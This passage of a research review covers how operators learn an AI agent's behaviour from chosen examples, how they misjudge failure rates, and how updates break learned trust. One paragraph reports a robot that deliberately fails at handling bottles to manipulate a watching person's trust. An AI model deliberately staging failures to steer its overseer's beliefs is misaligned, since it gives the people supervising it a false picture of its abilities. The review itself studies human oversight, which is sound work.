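Here a is 1 if the agent takes a particular action in state s and 0 if it does not, a′ is the corresponding value for s′, and β controls how much similarity counts. An assignment is improbable if it gives different actions to similar states. For example, if a new state has a similarity of 0.8 to a clip in which a car brakes and 0.2 to one in which it does not, braking scores 0.8. The learner predicts braking because the score is above 0.5. The selection program repeatedly adds the example that leaves the fewest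 wrong predictions elsewhere.

Lage and colleagues simulated both learners in a grid world where the colour of each tile determined its reward, a small Pac-Man maze, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent sees six blood measurements and decides which of two drugs to give. With few exceptions, each learner did best with examples chosen for it. The table shows how often the simulated learners predicted the right action in states outside the examples. It covers the sets of examples that the researchers later showed to people.

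| Examples chosen for | HIV: imitator | HIV: goal-inferrer | Grid: imitator | Grid: goal-inferrer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 89% | 44% | 63% | 20% |
| Goal-inferrer | 76% | 91% | 24% | 91% |

The researchers then recruited 147 people, each of whom saw one set of examples for one task and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The examples stayed on the screen throughout. Afterwards, participants described how they had made their predictions.

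In the HIV task, 78% of people described some form of imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood tests, and only one person described inferring a goal. People were right 45% of the time with examples chosen for an imitator and 33% of the time with examples chosen for a goal-inferrer, a statistically significant difference. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

The nine questions probably exaggerate the benefit of matching. Lage and colleagues picked questions that preserved the contrast between matched and mismatched examples. On these, the simulated imitator's accuracy fell from 67% to 33% with mismatched examples, compared with a drop from 89% to 76% across all states. The imitator's set of examples also had twelve separate states, while the other set had four runs of three consecutive states, which were probably more alike. People may have done better with the first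 set simply because it was more varied.

In the grid world, the choice of examples made no significant difference to accuracy (38% against 37%, with 20% expected from guessing). About 27% of participants described inferring a goal. One wrote that "the computer seems to be always working towards a blue square". Another 15% described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. Participants who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation.

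This comparison does not show that inferring the agent's goal caused the higher scores, so it does not establish that operators should learn to look for goals. Participants chose their own way of reasoning and described it only after the test. Those who had worked out that blue tiles were the agent's goal could say so, but those who had tried and failed might have had only comparisons to report. More attentive people may also have been more likely to find the goal and to answer carefully. The groups had only 20 and 11 people, and the comparison leaves out more than half of those who did the task.

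Some participants also relied on features that neither simulated learner used. In the grid world, a few thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by colour. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the bar charts. So a developer who correctly guesses that viewers imitate can still choose poor examples if she and the viewers disagree about which situations are similar.

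### Examples that suit more than one viewer

Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate more in unfamiliar domains, but a developer rarely knows in advance how a particular operator reasons. A companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), tested whether any examples work for both simulated learners. Some did in the HIV and Pac-Man tasks, but none did in the grid world.

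A cautious developer could choose the set with the best result for the learner it suits least:

max_T min_M ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*).

For the HIV sets in the table, the lowest accuracy is 44% with the imitator's examples and 76% with the goal-inferrer's, so she would choose the goal-inferrer's. If she instead wanted the highest average accuracy, she should choose the imitator's examples only if more than about 78% of viewers imitate. About 78% of participants described imitation, so the two sets would be about equally good on average. Real people scored far lower than the simulated learners, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a robust set can reduce average accuracy only slightly even when most viewers reason the same way.

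None of the sets that Lage and colleagues tested in the grid world offered such a compromise, but a developer with more time can combine examples. For the car at the blockage, she could add two clips with a 15-minute detour, one in which the car waits 27 minutes instead and one in which it takes the detour to avoid a 33-minute wait. The goal-inferrer learns little from them, but the imitator gets cases for long detours and the projecting viewer sees a second choice that she would not have made. This takes four clips instead of two. Huang and colleagues found that people should see every strategy, which also favours variety over precise tailoring.

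### What research on concepts adds

Lage and colleagues based their imitating learner on exemplar theory, which Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978. According to this theory, people classify a new object by its similarity to particular objects they remember. According to the main alternative, prototype theory, people compare it with an average or ideal member of each category. Kim and colleagues use "prototype" differently, to mean a real case from a dataset rather than an idea in the learner's mind.

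The two theories predict different effects from an unusual example. Suppose clips show a car letting others merge at 20, 25, 30 and 90 km/h, and refusing at 50, 55, 60 and 65. Asked about 85 km/h, an exemplar learner thinks of the clip at 90 and expects the car to give way. A prototype learner compares 85 with the average speed for each response, 41 for giving way and 57.5 for refusing, and expects the car to refuse. The clip at 90 also changes what the prototype learner expects at ordinary speeds. Without it, the average for giving way would be 25, and she would expect the car to refuse at 45 km/h. With it, she expects the car to give way. An unusual clip can therefore teach an exemplar learner about similar cases while giving a prototype learner a worse idea of normal ones. Lage and colleagues did not test which theory fits people who watch agents.

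Classroom research offers advice that depends less on choosing between these theories. *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (Booth, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reviews 35 papers on how people and robots teach each other, including several on policy summaries, and recommends all four steps of variation theory. The first two steps are repetition and contrast. A contrast might change the wait from 9 minutes to 11 and keep everything else the same. The third step, generalisation, keeps the important feature the same and changes the rest, such as the street, the weather and the traffic. The last step, fusion, changes everything at once, as on a real drive.

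The order is meant to help learners separate what matters from what is incidental. In one study the review cites, students solving statistical word problems did best after several examples with the same structure but different surface details, and those who knew the least mathematics benefited most. Many summaries start with fusion, the last step in the order. Booth and colleagues note that Sequeira and Gervasio relied on fusion, and argue that people also need contrast and generalisation to learn the limits of a robot's behaviour.

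They also draw on analogical transfer theory, which concerns how people use a familiar case to understand a new one. Learners do better when they compare two cases side by side than when they study them separately, and they are poor at recalling a relevant case without a prompt. Poor recall is a problem for an operator who imitates, because she would have to remember the right clip while at the wheel, whereas Lage and colleagues' participants could look back at the examples. A system that displayed the most similar earlier clip could help, if she had time to look at it.

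Booth and colleagues base their case mostly on studies of school subjects and negotiation, and in their review they do not test the four steps on people learning about robots. The steps also work only if the designer already knows which features matter.

### Correcting viewers who expect the AI to agree with them

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested projection more directly in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, though with an image classifier that makes single decisions. They asked people which of two labels the classifier had given to a photograph. In one case, the classifier had labelled a barn as a flagpole, so a person who saw a barn and assumed the classifier agreed would answer incorrectly.

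Bayesian teaching chooses examples according to how strongly they would lead a modelled learner to the AI's answer:

P(τ | y\*, d\*) ∝ f_L(y\* | d\*, τ).

Here d\* is the photograph, y\* is the AI's label, τ is a set of example images, and f_L is the probability that the learner gives the photograph that label after seeing the examples. For the barn, participants saw two training images of barns and two of flagpoles. Applying the same method to pixels instead of whole images produced saliency maps.

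Participants without examples or maps predicted the AI's label correctly 85% of the time when the AI was right and 33% when it was wrong. With helpful examples and maps, they did so 79% and 44% of the time. Their overall accuracy rose from 50% to 55%, but the AI had got two-thirds of the test photographs wrong. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same rates would have given an overall accuracy of 80% without the examples and maps and 75% with them. At these rates, the examples and maps improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 36% of cases. They could still be worthwhile for an operator if missing a failure would do much more harm than doubting a success.

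The maps helped people anticipate the AI's mistakes. Carefully chosen examples helped people predict its correct answers better than random examples did, especially for unfamiliar categories such as similar breeds of dog, but had no significant effect when the AI was wrong. Yang and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that people project their own beliefs onto the AI, but it does little to show that examples alone can stop them.

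More recent work shows that people also project their preferences onto AI models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports a study in which 300 people made economic choices and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. When they could give some of 100 tokens to a stranger, people gave an average of 27 and predicted that the model would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems that people had faced themselves, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose.

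People who gave more tokens also expected the model to give more. Someone who gave 10 more than average predicted that the model would give about 3.5 more than others expected. People's generosity also predicted their answers to a problem they had not faced before, so they were not just repeating their earlier choices. Those with more experience of AI tools did not project noticeably less, and people projected about as strongly onto other people as onto the model. However, participants never saw any of the model's choices, so the study shows what people assume before they see examples but does not measure how far examples would change their minds.

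### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people conclude from a single example. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question x correctly. They then saw whether it had answered another question, x′, correctly and could revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues call the result the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f), where f is the model. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including chemistry and moral reasoning.

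For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. This fits the idea that they extend examples only to similar cases. A model's mistakes affected them more than its successes did. A program trained on their judgements estimated the average chance that they would revise at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. When a model failed an easy question, people doubted that it could answer a hard one, but passing the easy question had little effect on their estimate.

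These are sensible inferences about people, but they can fail for AI. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions players held after a series of swaps in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. In a small additional study with two kinds of question, participants' confidence predicted other people's accuracy better than it predicted language models' accuracy.

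Vafa and colleagues also conclude that larger models can match people's expectations less well when mistakes have serious consequences. Of eight models, GPT-4 had the best score for a user who relies on a model if she is at least 50% confident in it, but the worst for a user who requires 99% confidence. However, the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from estimated beliefs and 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the reversal is weak evidence for the conclusion. These models are also several generations old, and newer ones will fail on different questions.

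*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) also found that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks humans do, so they take a failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence that the system is bad overall. But *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find that errors on easy tasks reduced people's reliance on AI significantly more than errors on hard ones. In that study, 577 people used an AI to make diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, and relied on it less when it made more errors. People may draw conclusions about difficulty without acting on them, or the effect may depend on the task.

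### Can simulated viewers replace people?

Testing every set of examples on people is slow, so a developer might want to use simulated learners instead. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that these may not predict how people respond. On the grid-world questions, their simulated learners were right 78% to 100% of the time with matched examples and 11% to 22% of the time with mismatched ones, but whether the examples matched made no significant difference for people.

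Language models seem more promising because they can read examples and explanations as a person would. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) by using language models as simulators, which had to predict the output of text classifiers that sorted film reviews, biographies and other texts. Each classifier got half of the test texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true label would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the classes, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any examples of its behaviour.

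The explanations barely changed the simulators' predictions. For one set of biographies, the simulator got the same score whether the explanation associated dentists with teeth or contained a misleading list of academic words. Poché and colleagues think that the simulators mostly solved the task themselves instead of working out what the classifier would do. In the same way, a simulated viewer of driving clips might predict that a car will stop at a red light because cars are supposed to, and useless clips would then score as highly as good ones.

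Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. In this version of the test, the best explanations simply revealed which class each label stood for, and gave no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the classifier's errors, using several simulators, and choosing tasks that the simulators cannot easily solve alone. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning. Stronger models may use explanations better, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

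Training a simulator on people's answers may work better than asking a general model to act like a person. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small and much older language model, on their survey. When given a pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and a pair that did not, BERT ranked the pair that changed beliefs higher 81% of the time. GPT-4, given ten examples, did so 64% of the time, barely better than the 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was correct. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) also reports a close fit to human answers after training models on them.

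Such a simulator still has to predict people's reactions to examples they have never seen. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models can respond to similar wording where people would respond to meaning, so success on old experiments does not guarantee success on new ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a count in which only one of 53 studies compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with those of people. Simulated groups can also be too uniform, as *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found in a game about reading other players' intentions. This would hide the differences between viewers that make examples hard to choose. For now, a simulator is best used to narrow hundreds of possible sets of examples to a few, which the developer then tests on people.

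### An experiment to settle the dispute

Most of these studies measured how accurate people were, but several ways of reasoning can lead to the same answer. A better test would use situations in which they lead to different answers. For example, after the two clips of the car with a 5-minute detour, two questions are enough to tell the three viewers apart.

| How the viewer predicts | 20-minute wait or 15-minute detour | 7-minute wait or 6-minute detour |
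|---|---|---|
| Infers the car's priorities | Waits | Waits |
| Copies the closest clip | Takes the detour | Waits |
| Expects the car to choose as she would | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |

Before showing any clips, the researchers would ask participants what they would do themselves and which situations they consider similar. They would then randomly assign each person a set of clips chosen for one of the three kinds of viewer, or a varied random set. They would need several sets of each kind, so that the result did not depend on one clip that happened to work well. They would also instruct some participants to look for the car's priorities or to find the closest clip. Assigning these instructions at random would show whether goal inference improves predictions, which Lage and colleagues' comparison could not establish.

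Every participant would do both a familiar task, such as driving, and an unfamiliar one, such as the disguised HIV treatment. If each person reasoned the same way in both tasks, developers could test each operator once and tailor her examples from then on. If the task determined how people reasoned, developers could use one set of examples per task for everyone. If the varied random clips worked as well as the tailored ones, developers would not need a model of the viewer.

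## Whether unusual examples distort judgements of frequency and trust

A clip of a crash shows an operator what a crash looks like, but not how often to expect one. People who favour showing failures argue that an operator who has never seen one will be slow to step in. Others worry that a few striking failures will make a reliable agent look dangerous, so that the operator takes over needlessly or stops using it. The dispute concerns both how selecting unusual cases changes their share of what people see and whether people allow for that selection.

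### How one crash in 700 steps becomes one in five examples

The better of Huang and colleagues' two driving agents crashed about once every 700 steps, or about 14 times per 10,000 steps (0.14%). To build their summaries, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps, kept the 1,000 most critical and showed ten of those. If all 14 crashes were among the 1,000 critical steps, the crash rate there would be 1.4%. If two of the ten examples then happened to show crashes, the viewer would see a crash in 20% of the examples, and crashes would look about 140 times as common as they are, even though every example is genuine.

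Part of this gap can come from counting crashes per clip rather than per step. If the examples were random clips of 40 steps, about 5.6% of them would contain a crash, even though only 0.14% of steps do. Anyone who gives the operator a crash rate has to say whether it refers to steps, clips or whole drives.

To recover the true rate p from the share q of examples that show a crash, the viewer needs to know how likely each kind of step was to become an example:

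p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] · (s₀ / s₁),

where s₁ is the share of crashes that she sees and s₀ is the share of other steps that she sees. Here q is 0.2, s₁ is 2/14 and s₀ is 8/9,986, which gives odds of 0.0014, or 14 crashes to 9,986 other steps.

She cannot work out s₀ or s₁ from the examples alone. Even if she knows that all ten came from the 1,000 most critical steps and that no crashes happened outside them, the recording could contain anything from 2 to 992 crashes, a rate between 0.02% and 9.9%. The developer has the recording and can give her the count.

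An overestimate does not always lead to a bad decision. Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each takeover and 100 points for a crash, and a takeover always prevents a crash. She should take over whenever the chance of a crash is above 1%. If she thinks the chance in critical steps is 20% when it is really 1.4%, she still makes the right decision, because both figures are above 1%. But if she also expects a 20% chance on an empty road, she will take over unnecessarily. If she lost only 20 points for a crash, the threshold would be 5%, and she would take over too often in critical steps as well.

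### Whether people allow for the selection

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, tested whether people correct for this kind of bias. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 balls, which was equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red balls, with the rest blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, showed every red one, and showed each blue one with a probability of 10%. Participants then guessed how many red balls the urn contained, and could win €10 for a correct guess. If red balls stand for failures, this is like a summary with every failure and a tenth of the successes. Even with 10 red balls in the urn, about half the balls shown would be red on average.

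Three groups of 62 people received different instructions. The group told the exact rule guessed 60 red balls 31.3% of the time, close to the correct third. The group told only that they would not see every draw guessed 60 in 53.1% of cases, and the group told nothing about missing draws did so in 56.6%. A general warning that the sample was incomplete therefore helped little, if at all. Participants' confidence did not track their accuracy, as with Amir and Amir's Pac-Man viewers. It rose over the ten rounds in every group and was about the same in all three.

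However, knowing how examples were selected is not always enough to prevent distorted judgements. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) asked people to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them mainly numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. They had passed a test on how this worked, so someone who had guessed "above" could infer that each number they had not been shown was below 100, and 70 on average.

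In one task, people typically saw 130, 130, 150 and 70, with two numbers missing. The best estimate was

(130 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 6 ≈ 103,

but the average of the visible numbers was 120. The median answer was 110. This looks like a partial correction, but few people consistently made one. About half the participants answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of these either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers completely. A developer who measured only operators' average estimate could miss a group that needs much more help than the rest.

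Practice with feedback on six earlier tasks did not reduce people's neglect of the numbers missing from the screen, but a reminder to pay attention to those numbers lowered it from an average of 0.50 to 0.30. On this scale, 0 is full correction and 1 is complete neglect. People also neglected the missing numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, although the correction itself was no harder. An operator following ten complicated driving clips may likewise have little attention left for what the clips leave out.

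These experiments used balls and numbers that people knew nothing else about. Most drivers would realise that a car on sale cannot crash in a fifth of its journeys, but they would know less about an unfamiliar agent, such as a search-and-rescue robot. Selection neglect can also make people too optimistic. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect when people in an investment game learned from other people's outcomes. An operator who sees only an agent's successes could make the same mistake.

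### Rare events in numbers and in experience

Studies of gambling have found that people who learn from their own experience often give rare events too little weight. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between two options. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others sampled outcomes by clicking on two buttons for as long as they liked, then chose one button to play for money.

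One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. An operator faces a similar choice when she decides whether to give an agent a little attention to avoid a rare crash. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of those who read the probabilities chose it, compared with 28% of those who sampled outcomes. Over six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average.

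The students who sampled made a median of only 15 draws per problem, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied, just as most sets of fifty random clips miss a one-in-1,000 behaviour. Their choices reflected what they had seen. When the rare event was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option that contained it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the other students.

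Fox and Hadar attributed the difference between choices based on description and choices based on experience to people's small samples, while other researchers thought that experience also changed how people weighted what they saw (recounted in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino, 2013). *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause, but a difference remained when the samples matched the true probabilities almost exactly.

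People in the gambling and urn studies may be making much the same mistake, treating the cases they have seen as typical, even though the results seem to point in opposite directions. A small random sample usually contains too few rare events, while a selected one usually contains too many. An operator whose course included two crashes in ten examples might therefore start out overcautious, then stop expecting the car to crash at all after watching it drive safely for months. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

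### Training people with failures

The strongest evidence for showing failures comes from a series of Berlin experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and proposed a diagnosis, which participants could check by looking up readings such as tank levels and gas flows. In the first study (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*), some trainees received false diagnoses from the aid, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often when there was no alarm.

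Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite case, in which the aid failed to raise an alarm. They warned all 24 participants, who were engineering students, that this could happen. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

In the test, the aid detected nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of those who had experienced misses in training, 18.2% overlooked this fault, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning. At the next miss, 18.2% and 22.2% overlooked the fault, so the second group seems to have learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. Each group had around ten people, so one person's answer changes these percentages by about ten points, but the first difference is hard to attribute to chance (p < 0.01).

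The lesson was narrow, however. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Similarly, clips of a car failing to detect pedestrians might not prepare an operator for the mistakes it makes when merging. The operator would need examples of each main kind of failure.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. Half saw an automated aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a wrong one. Two of the 44 people who had seen the earlier failure followed this later diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44.

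These studies support letting operators experience failures, but they don't show how much a summary can exaggerate the frequency of failures. In Bahner and colleagues' study, the aid missed two of ten faults during training and two of 14 during the test, so the training only slightly overstated the failure rate. The trainees were also operating the system when it failed, which may be more memorable than watching a clip.

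### Better judgement or more caution

To tell better judgement from a general loss of trust, a researcher has to count needless takeovers as well as necessary ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, combines the two in the measure

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of dangerous steps in which the operator takes over, F is the share of safe steps in which she does so, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The table applies this to the 1,000 critical steps from the driving example, with made-up takeover rates.

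| Operator | Crashes prevented, of 14 | Needless takeovers, of 986 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing failures | 7 | 99 | 1.28 |
| Afterwards, with better judgement | 11 | 99 | 2.07 |
| Afterwards, with more caution only | 11 | 308 | 1.28 |

A test that contained only dangerous situations would give the last two operators the same score.

Huang and colleagues' Pong study shows signs of a general loss of trust. People who had seen the agent make one wrong move took over more often when the ball was about to reach the paddle. But they also took over more often (p < 0.01) in a state where the paddle still had plenty of time and that participants had not considered critical beforehand.

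In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people's trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking carefully even as their trust returned. Among people who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the failure looked up 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, without taking significantly longer.

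The difference may come from what people could do about their doubts. In the life-support task, someone who distrusted a diagnosis could check it with a few clicks and then accept it. In Pong, people could only take over or leave the agent alone. Driving is closer to Pong, because a driver often cannot check what the car will do before it does it. Failure clips should therefore cause fewer needless takeovers if the operator can also check the agent's plans.

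People can also check the readings and still follow a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that contradicted it, and four of these could not correctly recall what they had seen. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training cannot prevent people from relying too heavily on such aids, but the later experiment suggests that training can make the resulting errors less common.

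Lowering trust is sometimes useful in itself. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that handles bottles and a glass while a person watches. If the person seems too trusting, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person is more likely to step in when it reaches for the glass. This could prevent a serious accident, but it also gives the person a false idea of how well the robot handles bottles.

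### Counts, reasons and mixed sets

The most direct remedy is to put a count beside each clip, such as "14 crashes in 10,000 steps". The total number of steps matters as well as the crash rate, because Klingebiel and Zhu found that people who decide from samples respond to how much confidence the sample justifies. One crash in 700 steps is nearly the same rate as 14 in 10,000, but it is much weaker evidence. A count may not remove the distortion entirely, because people who read probabilities tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than they are.

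Huang and colleagues' Pong study came close to testing this remedy, but no group received both examples and the agent's win rate. Gambling research is only a partial substitute. *Description-Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option*, for instance, studied people who read about one option and sampled the other. An operator would instead receive both kinds of information about the same agent.

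A developer could instead explain why each clip is in the summary. The urn experiment suggests that a vague note such as "selected highlights" would do little. An exact rule such as "the most critical state from each of ten clusters" would not help either, because nobody could work out a crash rate from it. A better label would also describe what is missing, such as "The car crashed here. This summary leaves out 9,000 less critical steps in which it did not crash." Enke's reminder worked in a similar way. However, there seems to be no test of such labels with people learning about an agent.

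Mixing typical and unusual clips is the only one of these remedies with direct support from a study of agents, Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger experiment. However, the researchers always used equal numbers of each kind, did not test whether stating the ratio helped, and asked about the agents' abilities, not how often they failed. A short summary cannot keep the true proportions. At one crash per 700 steps, a set with two crashes would need about 1,400 examples. The developer would have to say something like "Two of these ten examples are crashes, but in normal driving only about two in 1,400 would be."

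To compare the remedies, researchers could train one driving agent that crashes once in 700 steps and another that crashes once in 70. They would choose ten similar examples for each, including two crashes. The agents would then look about equally dangerous, so if people supervised the more crash-prone one more closely, the labels shown with the examples would probably be the reason. One group would see only the examples, a second would also see counts, and a third would be told why the examples were chosen and what was left out. A fourth would see more ordinary driving in place of some critical states, with the ratio stated.

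Participants would estimate each agent's crash rate, then supervise both agents in a simulator that records missed crashes and needless takeovers. They would repeat this after several uneventful hours, when the examples' effect might have worn off. If counts corrected people's estimates but not their takeovers, developers would have to change the clips. If reasons and omissions worked without a stated rate, developers could use them for published incidents, where nobody knows the true rate.

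## Whether what was learned holds in new situations and improves supervision

Operators learn about an agent from its past behaviour, but they supervise it on new roads, in new weather and often after a software update. Researchers disagree about how much of an operator's mental model stays accurate after such changes. They also disagree about whether an accurate mental model improves supervision, because the operator still has to judge whether she could do better than the agent, and then act in time.

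An agent's goals carry over to new situations, but in the experiment by Frost and colleagues, even people who had watched the agent in unfamiliar states did little better than guessing. The agent stayed the same in that study, but examples that were accurate when the operator saw them can become false after an update.

### When an update makes old lessons wrong

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes with elderly patients.

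Suppose she sees 1,000 patients. The old system makes 50 mistakes, none of them with elderly patients, and she catches them all because she checks everyone else herself. The new one makes 20 mistakes, all with elderly patients, whom she does not check. Although the new system makes fewer mistakes, the number that affect patients rises from 0 to 20.

Bansal and colleagues call an update from system h₁ to system h₂ locally compatible with a user's mental model if, for every case x,

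[m(x) ∧ A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)).

Here m(x) is true if she trusts the system with case x, and A(x, u) is true if u is the right action. This means the new system must be right in every case where she trusted the old one and the old one was right. Developers rarely know what each user trusts, so the researchers also define a compatibility score, the share of the old system's correct answers that the new one also gets right. For the doctor's update, the score is 930 out of 950, or 98%. It is this high even though all the new mistakes are in cases she doesn't check.

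To test the effect on people, the researchers had online workers decide whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers could not learn to judge the boxes themselves, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, for example about blue squares. Accepting its advice earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have a computer find the correct answer, which earned them nothing.

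After 75 of the 150 boxes, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Some workers got a new version that made mistakes only on some of the boxes the old one got wrong, such as small blue squares, and their performance improved. Others got a version that made mistakes on boxes the old one got right, and they did worse than they would have with no update.

The rewards show how much an outdated rule can cost. The table gives average earnings in cents per box, assuming that Marvin always fails on the same kinds of box and that the incompatible version's mistakes do not overlap with the old ones.

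| What the worker does | Before the update | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of Marvin's advice | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uses the rule she learned before the update | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Learns the new rule | – | 3.4 | 3.4 |

After an incompatible update, a worker who keeps using her old rule earns less than someone who has learned nothing and accepts everything. Even if she learns the new rule perfectly, the update raises her earnings by only 0.2 cents per box. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' study found out after every box whether they had been right, so they could notice the change and adapt. An operator who learned from clips before her car's update might get no such feedback until the car made a mistake in traffic.

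Developers can limit the problem by training the new system to keep the old one's correct answers. If L is the usual training loss and y is the correct answer, Bansal and colleagues minimise

L(x, y, h₂) + λ · 1[h₁(x) = y] · L(x, y, h₂),

where the bracket is 1 if the old system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and λ sets the size of the extra penalty. They tried this with predictions of reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Without the penalty, systems retrained on 5,000 cases instead of 200 kept only 40% to 76% of the earlier correct answers. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. With the penalty, developers could make an update somewhat more compatible at little cost in accuracy, but high compatibility could cost much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted the penalty to individual users, which improved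 the trade-off by at most about 13% on average, with large differences between users.

### Showing people what an update changed

The alternative is to teach people about the change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways to do this with an agent that collected coloured balls in a grid world. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected any moves they disagreed with. A program then chose a new policy from a set trained in advance, matching as many of their corrections as possible.

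Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. One group saw both policies on the board where they had just corrected the agent, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group only read that the agent had changed, and the new policy took effect automatically. The analysis covered 280 people, with 62 to 76 in each group.

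Many updates made the agent worse, and in the control group only 65% raised its average score across 18 test boards. People who saw the board with the largest difference between the old and new policies were best at choosing the policy with the higher average. When the new policy was worse, 72.7% of their choices were correct, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had given feedback on. The second group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, although the researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. A replay of the same board can show that the agent now avoids one mistake without showing the new mistakes it makes elsewhere.

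The same-board group was better at judging whether the update had helped on that board. They also rated their demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A developer who relied on that rating could therefore choose the method that hides harmful updates.

At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. The agents of people who had seen the largest differences scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. Only in the largest-differences group did people who let the agent play have significantly better agents than people who played themselves. This suggests that their trust matched their agents' ability, but the comparisons of people's choices appear to treat each person's rounds as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

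Showing only the board with the largest difference can also mislead people. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the 18th. The average score rises by about 0.4, but a viewer who sees only the loss will probably reject the update, which would be a mistake if she is deciding whether to install it. Seeing that board might still help a supervisor, provided she also learned that it was one of 18. Solomon and colleagues asked people to compare policies, not to predict what the new one would do, so it is unclear whether those people could have supervised it.

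### From prediction to takeover

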